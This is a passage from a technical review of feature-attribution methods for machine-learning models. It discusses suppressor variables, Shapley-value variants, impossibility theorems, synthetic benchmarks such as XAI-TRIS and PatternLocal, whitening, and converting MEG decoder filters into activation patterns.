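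To diagnose a model, an expert compares the highlighted features with what they know about the subject. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease may reject a sound model because its map highlights age. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex can't tell from the attribution whether the model favours one sex or is removing the effect of sex from another feature, which would make its output less dependent on sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in photographs. A watermark that acts purely as a suppressor can get a high score, even though the model has not learned to read the class from it and may do just as well on images without it.

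In scientific discovery, a false lead costs money. A biologist who tests a gene because a map highlighted it expects the gene to be related to the disease. A map that highlights X₂ is even more misleading as a guide to interventions, because changing X₂ would not change the class. Requiring highlighted features to be associated with the class offers little protection here. X₁ meets that requirement, but changing it would not change the class either, because X₁ is an effect of the class. Haufe and colleagues compare such an intervention to treating a symptom and expecting the underlying condition to go away.

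The statistical association property can also hinder discovery. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a target that is the product of two independent features, Y = X₁·X₂. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with Y, but together they determine it completely. The example fails with the values 0 and 1, which Martin and Haufe use, because each feature is then associated with the product. Any method with the property would have to give both features a score of zero. Yet Haufe and colleagues themselves list unknown interactions between genes among the things researchers hope to find with attribution methods. The property is therefore too strong for this purpose as a strict requirement on single features. It would need an exception for features that are informative only in combination, but one that excludes suppressors, which also help only in combination.

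### The case for giving credit

Someone who maintains the classifier has good reasons to want x₂ on the map. If the second sensor gets stuck at zero, accuracy drops from 95% to 84%. If the correlation between the two noises changes sign, perhaps because someone rewired the equipment, accuracy drops to 72%. The maintainer could not foresee either failure from a map that marked only x₁. The score also changes faster with x₂ than with x₁. On this view, an explanation of a model should report what the model computes, and whether x₂ is associated with the class is a separate question that anyone can answer from the data alone.

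Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for this position. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The target may cause the features in the world, but the algorithm's inputs cause its output however the data arose. One finds the effect of an input by setting it to a value and leaving the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, which is the interventional rule.

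Janzing and colleagues' counterexample to the conditional rule resembles the nurse's duplicate reading. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let the two features always be equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is ¼, even though f does not depend on x₂. The interventional value is 0. The original goal of SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, was to compute conditional values, with interventional values as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the goal should have been to compute the interventional values.

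Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional rule. When features are related, many formulas give the same outputs on all realistic inputs, but the interventional rule explains them differently, which makes it possible to hide what a model is doing. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed about the same. This is a strong argument against relying on interventional scores alone when auditing for discrimination by proxy. The interventional rule also feeds the network unrealistic combinations of features, on which the network may behave erratically.

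Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. For a rejected loan applicant, they recommend the interventional rule. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by each rule, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, the interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the weight and μᵢ the feature's average. The score falls by this same amount when the feature is set to its average. The test measured only the model's prediction, not whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

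Chen and colleagues recommend the conditional rule for biological discovery. Using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, they picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. When they explained a sparse linear model with each rule, the conditional rule recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional rule did, because it spread credit among correlated genes where the model had picked one. But this simulation contains no suppressors. The 40 genes cause the response, so any gene correlated with one of them will normally be associated with the response too. The experiment therefore supports sharing credit among informative features, but it doesn't test whether an uninformative feature should receive any.

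*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between the two rules as still controversial. Settling it would not resolve the dispute about suppressors, because neither rule has the statistical association property. Frye and colleagues show that when a model predicts as well as the data allow, its conditional values depend only on how well each set of features predicts the label. How well each set predicts is a fact about the data, but the set containing both x₁ and x₂ predicts better than x₁ alone.

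### Changing the world and editing the input

Much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what it means to change a feature. Haufe and colleagues give an example without leftover noise. Let Y and X₂ be independent, and let

X₁ = Y − X₂.

The best model has weights (1, 1), since X₁ + X₂ = Y. Suppose Y = 5 and X₂ = 2, so X₁ = 3 and the output is 5.

If someone changes X₂ to 4 in the world, X₁ becomes 5 − 4 = 1 and the output is still 1 + 4 = 5, so in this sense the model's output does not depend on X₂. If someone instead changes only the entry for X₂ in the file to 4, X₁ stays at 3 and the output becomes 7. The output in this second sense depends on X₂ as strongly as on X₁.

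Both calculations are correct. Haufe and colleagues have the first in mind when they say that the model is invariant to changes in X₂, and Janzing and colleagues have the second in mind when they defend the interventional rule. A technician asking what a broken sensor would do needs the second, while a doctor asking how the prediction would change as a patient aged needs the first, because the patient's blood pressure would change too. Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. The interventional score gives the effect of editing the input without any assumptions about the world, but reading it as the effect of changing the patient requires many.

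*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes the response of other features in the Shapley calculation, separating the direct effect of setting a feature from its indirect effect through the features that respond. If all the averages are zero, setting X₂ to 2 has a direct effect of +2 on the output and an indirect effect of −2 through X₁, for a total of zero. But the method averages this total with the result for the order in which X₁ comes first. In that order X₁ is already fixed and can't respond, so X₂ adds its full 2. The average is 1, so the suppressor still gets credit. Knowing the causal structure does not by itself remove the credit, which also depends on whether one fixes X₁ or lets it respond while measuring the effect of X₂.

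Two people who agree on both calculations can still disagree about which one "important" refers to on a map with no caption. Readers often assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target, so Haufe and colleagues are right that whoever publishes the map should be responsible for making its meaning clear.

### Causal-context Shapley values

Martin and Haufe tried to build a Shapley value that considers features in combination without giving credit to suppressors. Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

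G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this population 15% have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who does.

For a patient with a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, 21% if the patient ate 60, and less than 0.1% if the patient ate 100. A big breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large carbohydrate intake a negative score, which a careless reader might take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. In causal terms, G is a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes.

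Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context of a set of features S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The notation do(S) means that someone sets the features in S from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The score is then a weighted average over all possible contexts, as in an ordinary Shapley value. When glucose is the context for breakfast, its level has been set by hand and carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets a score of zero. When breakfast is the context for glucose, setting it is the same as observing it, because breakfast has no causes in this model. Knowing the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and glucose gets the credit.

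The versions can be compared on the example X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y and X₂ are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance, at the point X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 2.

| Shapley value | X₁ | X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Conditional | 3.25 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Causal | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Causal-context | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |

The causal-context scores don't add up to the output. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating a feature and its context differently. They prove that a feature scores zero if no open path connects it to the target in the causal graph. The method therefore has the statistical association property as long as every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. The product of two ±1 features violates that condition, and there the method credits both features, which is the more useful answer.

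The method requires a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects two of them. Data alone do not generally determine the graph. In one experiment, Martin and Haufe recovered it from the data for 3,000 simulated systems, but these were linear with non-Gaussian noise, a special case in which the data are sufficient. The number of contexts doubles with each added feature, and each context requires training two models. The method cannot yet be applied to images, because a given pixel does not represent the same thing in every picture.

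Martin and Haufe also tested the method on measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists had already worked out. Two of the proteins often had negative ordinary Shapley values. Their scores under the new method were closer to what each protein showed on its own. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the correct scores for these data.

Even with a perfect graph, a sensor technician would have to examine a particular network separately to find out what its output depends on. The method measures how the features relate to diabetes. It uses the target and the best possible predictions from each set of features, so two networks trained on the same data would get the same scores.

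### Whether attributions describe even the function

The case for giving X₂ credit assumes that an attribution at least describes the function correctly. It does for a linear model, since we can recover the weights from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can fail to describe the function correctly for other models.

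Two functions can give an input the same attribution score even when raising that input changes their outputs in opposite directions. The first function is f(x) = x, and the second rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x = 1 a score of 1 under both functions, because completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at x = 1 and at the baseline. Yet raising x a little above 1 raises the first function and lowers the second. A loan applicant who saw only the score could not tell whether to increase or decrease x.

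The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature moves within some range around its current value, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, the worst-case rate of correct answers under the first hypothesis plus the worst-case rate under the second is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

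The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the range in question, as a black image or a training set normally does. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. As in the example, the proof adjusts the function far from the input to give the score any desired value, while leaving the function's behaviour nearby unchanged. Linear models cannot be adjusted this way, so the theorem does not apply to the two-feature classifier. It also does not apply to the plain gradient, which correctly detects sensitivity to a small enough change.

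This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel, which seldom affects the output much. The results for tables are more worrying because banks and hospitals use SHAP on that kind of data.

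Dividing the difference between two outputs among the features is a different task, and completeness is a suitable requirement for it. But the theorem shows that a feature's positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output.

Correlated features cause problems for attribution under different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, given the nurse's two identical readings, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second, so a ranking faithful to each model has to differ between them. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable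 but leaves the two readings unordered.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the question is whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Such trials show how the output responds to edits of the input, so for the two-feature classifier they would reveal the weight of −0.8 on x₂. Finding out that x₂ is unrelated to the class would still require the data.

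## Synthetic images with known answers: extending patterns to non-linear networks

We know that x₂ carries no information about the class in the two-feature classifier because we wrote the equations that produce the data. Nobody has such equations for photographs or brain scans. If a heat map of a street scene marks the sky, the network may be using the sky to correct for lighting, it may have learned that objects of this class usually appear outdoors, or the attribution method may have failed. Haufe and colleagues list lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target as possible suppressors in photographs.

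Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by making the images themselves. They choose which pixels will differ between the classes and add noise unrelated to the class. They then train a network on these images and compare its attribution maps with the chosen pixels, called the ground truth. This lets them count errors instead of judging whether a map looks convincing.

### A linear benchmark

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built images of 8 × 8 pixels from three ingredients:

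x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η.

The class y is +1 or −1, and a is the signal's activation pattern. The disturbance has a fixed pattern d, multiplied by a random number ρ that is unrelated to the class. The last term, η, is correlated noise over the whole image, and the three λs set the strengths of the three terms. As in the simulated 64-channel recordings, the signal occupies the upper and lower left corners, and the disturbance occupies the upper left and upper right. The pixels in the upper right are suppressors because they contain the disturbance but no signal.

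Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each map by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one. A random map scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

LIME and two methods that shuffle a pixel's values levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost always right. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The activation pattern and FIRM came close to 1. LRP and the shuffling methods gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which has signal but no disturbance, than to the upper right, which has the disturbance but no signal. Results got worse when the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, where the disturbance always covers it.

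The activation pattern was almost certain to pass this test, because it is an estimate of a, and the ground truth is the set of pixels where a is not zero. The benchmark is more informative about the other methods, which had large errors.

### A pattern for every neuron

A neuron in a deep network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In many networks, a rectifier (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero. Each neuron is therefore a small linear decoder, and its weights may serve partly to cancel noise. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Learning how to explain neural networks* to extend activation patterns to deep networks, starting from the heartbeat example.

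Call a neuron's inputs x and its weighted sum y = wᵀx. Kindermans and colleagues split x into a signal, which varies with y, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. The simplest estimate of the signal's direction is the pattern for a single recovered signal, a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y). The rectifier complicates this. When y is negative the neuron outputs zero anyway, so its weights need to cancel only the noise that occurs when y is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for positive sums:

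a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y]).

Here E₊ is an average over the inputs that make y positive, and E is an average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that wᵀa₊ = 1.

They propose two methods. *PatternNet* repeats the calculation of the gradient, from the output back to the pixels, with each neuron's weights replaced by its pattern. The result is an estimate of the part of the image that the network detected. *PatternAttribution* replaces the weights with the product of weight and pattern, entry by entry, and estimates how much each pixel's signal contributed to the output. Two linear decoders from earlier show the difference:

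| Channels | Weights | PatternNet | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = s, x₂ = s + n | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

PatternAttribution gives no credit to the heartbeat channel, which contains no signal, or to the noisy copy of the signal, which the decoder ignores. For a linear decoder, it credits a channel only if the channel both contains the recovered signal and affects the output. This is probably close to what many people expect from an attribution map.

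In a deep network, the result depends on the assumptions that the weights have learned to cancel the distractor completely, that one direction describes each neuron's signal whenever the neuron is active, and that patterns estimated for one neuron at a time still make sense when combined. The method also requires the training images.

Kindermans and colleagues tested it on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's inputs and measured how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the model predicts poorly. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal's direction worked hardly better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns worked much better. The patterns had an advantage because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from this same criterion,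 although they tested them on new images. The weights' poor result is more important because it suggests that filters and patterns differ inside deep networks, as they do in brain decoders.

In a deletion test that replaced square patches with their average colour, the patterns for positive sums made the network's confidence fall by far the fastest. The simple pattern a did worse than the weights. But marking suppressors also improves a map's score on a deletion test, so this result does not show that PatternAttribution leaves them out.

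The linear benchmark does test for that, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored highest there among the neural-network methods that explain single images. Yet their maps for single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. This did not lower the methods' scores in the benchmark, where the signal is always in the same place.

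### Tetrominoes on smoothed noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made the tasks harder. Their images contain tetrominoes, the shapes of four joined squares familiar from the game Tetris, and the network has to distinguish classes defined by a T-shape and an L-shape. There are four tasks:

| Task | How the classes differ | What one pixel reveals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the upper left, or an L near the lower right | Its average brightness differs |
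| Multiplicative | The same places, but the shape weakens the noise beneath it | Only its variability differs |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other | Nothing |
| Moving shape | A T or an L at a random place and rotation | Almost nothing |

In the "white" version, the background noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In the "correlated" version, Clark and colleagues blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels share some of it. A pixel just outside the tetromino then contains no information about the class, but the network can use it to estimate and subtract the noise on the tetromino itself. A third version uses photographs as backgrounds.

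The ground truth for each image is the set of pixels the tetromino covers. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both shapes, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

For the XOR task, this departs from the statistical association property, which would require a blank map. Each pixel of the T reveals the class only in combination with the L, as with the product of two ±1 features. Wilming and colleagues had already noted that their definition would need to change when the information lies in dependencies between features.

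Clark and colleagues found that popular methods did not mark the tetrominoes consistently. The methods sometimes did worse than edge filters, which trace sharp changes in brightness without using the network. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reported in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had weaknesses here too. A likely reason is that each neuron has one pattern for all the images that activate it, although the informative pixels, or how they combine, can change from image to image.

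### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method, PatternLocal, that computes a new pattern for every image it explains. It has four steps:

1. Choose a simplified description of the image. This can be the pixels themselves, a smaller set of numbers that summarises them, or superpixels, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the image, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient. Call its weights w.
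3. Describe the training images in the same way, and compute the linear model's output ỹ = wᵀx for each. Weight each training image by a kernel, a function that gives more weight to images close to the one under study.
4. Regress each feature on ỹ, using those weights.

With a squared penalty of strength λ on the size of the scores, and with averages subtracted, the result is

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

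where the kernel weights enter both the covariance and the variance. This is the earlier pattern formula for a single signal, applied to a neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true class because regressing on the class would explain the task and ignore the network. They include the penalty to keep the estimate stable when there are few nearby images. In this formula, however, λ divides every score by the same number, so it changes the overall size of the map without changing its shape.

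Their worked example is an XOR problem with three features. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent, with means of zero, and let

x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d).

The class is the sign of s₁s₂, and x₃ is a suppressor. A perfect classifier can recover the product as

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

The gradient of f is (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃), which equals (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the local weights are (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁.

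Now compute the local model's output for other data points:

ỹ = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = (s₁ + d) + 2(s₂ − d) + d = s₁ + 2s₂.

The disturbance d cancels out of ỹ. Since x₃ consists only of d, its covariance with ỹ is zero, and so is its score. If s₁ and s₂ have a variance of 1, the covariances of x₁ and x₂ with ỹ are 1 and 2, the variance of ỹ is 5, and the three scores without a penalty are (0.2, 0.4, 0). The score of x₃ is also zero at any other point, because its covariance with ỹ is the variance of d times w₁ − w₂ + w₃, and that sum is zero for the gradient at every point.

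None of the three features is associated with the class on its own. PatternLocal still distinguishes x₁ and x₂ from x₃ because it measures association with the local model's output, which here is a mixture of s₁ and s₂.

The zero score for x₃ depends on the width of the kernel. Gjølbye and colleagues' proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, in which d is independent of s₁ and s₂. A kernel that favours nearby points changes those covariances. If d also has a variance of 1 and the kernel is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores at the same point become about (0.23, 0.35, 0.06). As the kernel narrows further, the weighted data form a round cloud and the scores become proportional to the original weights (1, 2, 1). Removing the suppressor therefore requires a wide kernel, but a narrow one is needed if the informative features differ between regions of the data. In a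 simulation with 2,500 points, Gjølbye and colleagues obtained scores for x₃ close to zero, while LIME, SHAP and the gradient gave it substantial importance.

### Results on tetrominoes and artificial lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues scored maps on two measures, and a perfect map scores 0 on both. The earth mover's distance measures how far one would have to move the map's importance to match the ground truth, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. The importance mass error is the share of the map's total importance that lies outside the ground truth.

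On XAI-TRIS images of 64 × 64 pixels, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks. But when a moving shape lay on correlated noise, PatternLocal did no better than the edge filters and sometimes did worse. In a separate XOR experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal's scores stayed about the same. This result is good evidence that PatternLocal handles the suppressors it was designed for.

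The comparison is not entirely even, because PatternLocal had several settings to adjust and the plain gradient had none. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings, including the width of PatternLocal's kernel, by trying up to 200 combinations and keeping the one whose maps came closest to the ground truth on a separate set of images. Someone with real images has no ground truth and would have to choose the kernel width another way.

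The second test used slices from brain scans of healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions in each. The network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. Here PatternLocal and LIME used superpixels. Gjølbye and colleagues report the scores for whole maps, and again for only the parts of each map with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1:

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, above 0.9 |
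|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

Over whole maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME among the eight methods it was compared with. Above the cut-off, it had the smallest distance, but all five gradient-based methods put a smaller share of importance outside the lesions. The results for those five varied widely, though, and the share for integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 0.43. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the cut-off is realistic because people usually look only at the strongest regions. That is reasonable, but their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong.

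The lesion images may also be a weak test of suppressors. In the paper's formula, a lesion replaces the tissue beneath it with a constant brightness, so the pixels inside it contain no tissue noise for the network to cancel using neighbouring pixels.

PatternLocal needs representative training data near each image it explains, and a hospital may not be able to share such data. It also needs a given position to mean roughly the same thing in every image. This is plausible for brain scans taken in a standard position, but not for holiday photographs.

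### Removing the correlations before training

If correlated noise creates suppressors, one might try removing the correlations from the data before training. *Whitening* does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated linear combinations of them that have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied four whitening methods and a related technique, partial regression, to XAI-TRIS images with correlated backgrounds. They then trained new networks on the transformed images and scored the maps of 16 attribution methods.

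Three closely related forms of whitening, including one called sphering, raised the average scores nearly to those for white noise. The other two techniques helped less, and the gains varied widely between attribution methods and networks.

The same study applied the techniques to the two-feature classifier and found nearly the reverse. Partial regression, which was among the least effective on images, is the only technique that gives the suppressor a weight of zero. It replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the others. With the earlier numbers, the new features are

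x₁′ = x₁ − (4/3)x₂
x₂′ = x₂ − 0.24x₁.

The best classifier on these features uses only x₁′, whereas after sphering the second feature still has a weight about 0.45 times the size of the first. Clark and colleagues point out that the success of partial regression does not carry over to more features, because each remainder then mixes many features.

Even in the two-feature case, whitening does not remove the suppressor. The preprocessing now does the subtraction that the classifier used to do, and x₁′ contains x₂. If the second sensor got stuck, the predictions would suffer as much as before. x₂′ now also correlates with the class, at about −0.49, because it contains some of x₁. A map that labels the new features with the old names would hide both facts. Whitening may make maps of images tidier, but finding out what the whole system depends on requires tracing the scores back through the transformation.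 Whitening also requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

### What the ground truth measures

All these benchmarks define the correct answer by where the researchers put the signal. This identifies where the information is, but a network may depend on only part of that information.

Suppose a network learns the linear tetromino task using only the lower right corner. If an L is there, it predicts one class, and otherwise the other. A faithful map would mark the L's position and leave the upper left corner blank. An activation pattern would mark both corners, because whenever a T is in the upper left, there is no L in the lower right. Covering the upper left corner would not change the network's output, yet the activation pattern would score better on the earth mover's distance. If the two positions are two thirds of the image's diagonal apart, half of the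 faithful map's importance would have to move that far, giving a distance of about 0.33, while a map that covered both shapes evenly would score 0. Gjølbye and colleagues used this distance to choose their settings.

The researchers recognise the problem. Gjølbye and colleagues report the importance mass error because it ignores informative pixels that a map leaves out, so the faithful map in this example would get a perfect score. Wilming and colleagues include a similar measure in the linear benchmark. But the scores still do not test faithfulness, because a map of both corners would also get a perfect score. In the linear benchmark, computing each pixel's covariance with the class can even produce an excellent map without a classifier.

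In the lesion images, whether a lesion is compact or irregular depends on its outline, which a network can detect only by comparing pixels on either side of it. But the ground truth includes the pixels in the middle of a lesion, which reveal little about its shape, and leaves out the healthy tissue just beyond the edge.

In the linear task, the background of the synthetic images is unrelated to the class, so a network that is right more than 90% of the time must depend on at least some of the pixels where a shape can appear. A map that marks none of those pixels is wrong about both the data and the network. If a map also marks the background, the method may be wrong, or the network may be using the background to cancel noise.

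Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the pixels that are both associated with the target and marked by a conventional attribution method. For the network that looks only at the lower right corner, this would correctly leave the L's position if the conventional method was faithful. In the XOR task it would leave no pixels, because no single pixel is associated with the target.

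## A brain-recording decoder: turning trained filters into cortical sources

Researchers don't choose where the signal goes in a real brain recording, so they can't count a map's errors as they can with tetrominoes. Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, which studies a network that identifies what a person is hearing. They made the network's first layers linear, converted those layers' weights into brain locations, and separately tested which properties of speech the network responds to.

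### Matching brain activity to speech

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce outside the head. In the dataset that Semenkov and colleagues used, 27 English speakers listened to four stories while 208 sensors recorded these fields. The network receives three seconds of a recording and has to find the matching three seconds of audio among 1,005 candidates, all from the last part of one story, which was not in the training data.

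A speech network called wav2vec 2.0 converts each piece of audio into an embedding, here a grid of numbers describing the sound over time. The decoder turns the MEG recording into a grid of the same size so that the two can be compared, and training makes matching grids more similar than mismatched ones. Averaged over six training runs, the decoder ranked the correct segment first 39.75% of the time and in the top ten 70.4% of the time, compared with about 0.1% and 1% for guessing.

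These figures do not show what in the recording the network relied on. Eye movements follow the linguistic structure of speech, and the heartbeat varies with the intensity of a story, so either could have helped. Semenkov and colleagues therefore removed the eye and heart components before training. Accuracy also depends on how much context the scoring allows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*What Are We Actually Decoding?*, 2026) pooled evidence across windows from the same sentence. On one MEG dataset, this raised the share of correct first choices from 44% to 52% without changing each window's underlying score.

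### What the pooling weights leave out

The recording passes through four linear steps before it reaches the rest of the network:

1. A pooling layer forms 270 "virtual channels". Each is a weighted average of the 208 sensors, with trained weights that are positive and add up to 1.
2. An unmixing layer forms 270 new weighted sums of the virtual channels, using the same weights for every participant.
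3. A projection with separate weights for each participant reduces these to 25 signals, called branches.
4. Each branch has a temporal filter, which replaces every value with a weighted sum of 15 neighbouring values, covering 150 milliseconds. All participants share these filters.

Non-linear layers then combine the branches into the grid that the network compares with the audio.

Semenkov and colleagues call the first step spatial attention, following an earlier decoder. Its weights stay fixed after training, unlike attention weights that a network computes for each input. They are easy to draw on a picture of the head, and on average they are large over the auditory cortex and some areas further forward. A reader could easily take this picture for a map of where the network gets its information.

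Averaging the pooling weights can make a sensor look important when it has no effect. Suppose there are three sensors and two virtual channels, with pooling weights of about (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The middle sensor has the largest average weight, 0.5 against 0.25 for each of the others. But if a later layer subtracts the second virtual channel from the first, the combined weights are (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the middle sensor has no effect on the result. Pooling weights are always positive, so they can't show the subtraction that a decoder uses to cancel noise.

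The weights that the network actually applies to a participant's sensors are the product of three matrices:

W = W_participant · W_unmixing · C,

where C holds the pooling weights. The three have 25 × 270, 270 × 270 and 270 × 208 entries, so W has one row of 208 sensor weights for each branch. Semenkov and colleagues accordingly describe the locations in their pooling maps as approximate. But the rows of W are still extraction filters, so to find where a branch's signal appears, one has to convert its row into an activation pattern using the covariance of the data.

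### Patterns for filters trained together

Each branch also has a temporal filter, so converting its spatial filter to a pattern requires the covariance of the temporally filtered recording. For an earlier MEG network with both kinds of filter, Zubarev, Zetter and colleagues (2018) instead multiplied each spatial filter by the covariance of the unfiltered recording in *Adaptive neural network classifier for decoding MEG signals*. Petrosyan, Sinkin and colleagues (2021) corrected this in *Decoding and interpreting cortical signals with a compact convolutional neural network*.

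Their recipe follows from the order of the operations. Write w for a branch's sensor weights, h for its temporal filter and x(t) for the sensor readings at time t. The branch's output is

r(t) = Σ h(τ) · [w·x(t − τ)] = w · [Σ h(τ) x(t − τ)],

where the sum runs over the time shifts τ. The second form says that filtering every sensor in time first, and then combining the sensors, gives the same result. Calling the filtered readings x̃(t), we have r(t) = w·x̃(t), which is an ordinary linear decoder of x̃. Its spatial pattern is therefore

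g ∝ Cov(x̃) w.

The same argument works for time. Let a(t) = w·x(t) be the branch's signal after the sensors have been combined. The temporal filter takes a weighted sum of 15 neighbouring values of a, so we can treat those values as 15 channels and h as their weights. The temporal pattern is

p ∝ Cov(a at the 15 time points) h.

Each pattern thus uses data that have already passed through the other filter. This matters because each filter removes only part of the noise and doesn't have to cancel the part that the other removes.

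Suppose a slow signal s reaches only the first of two sensors, while a fast disturbance d reaches both and is three times as strong in the second:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = 3d

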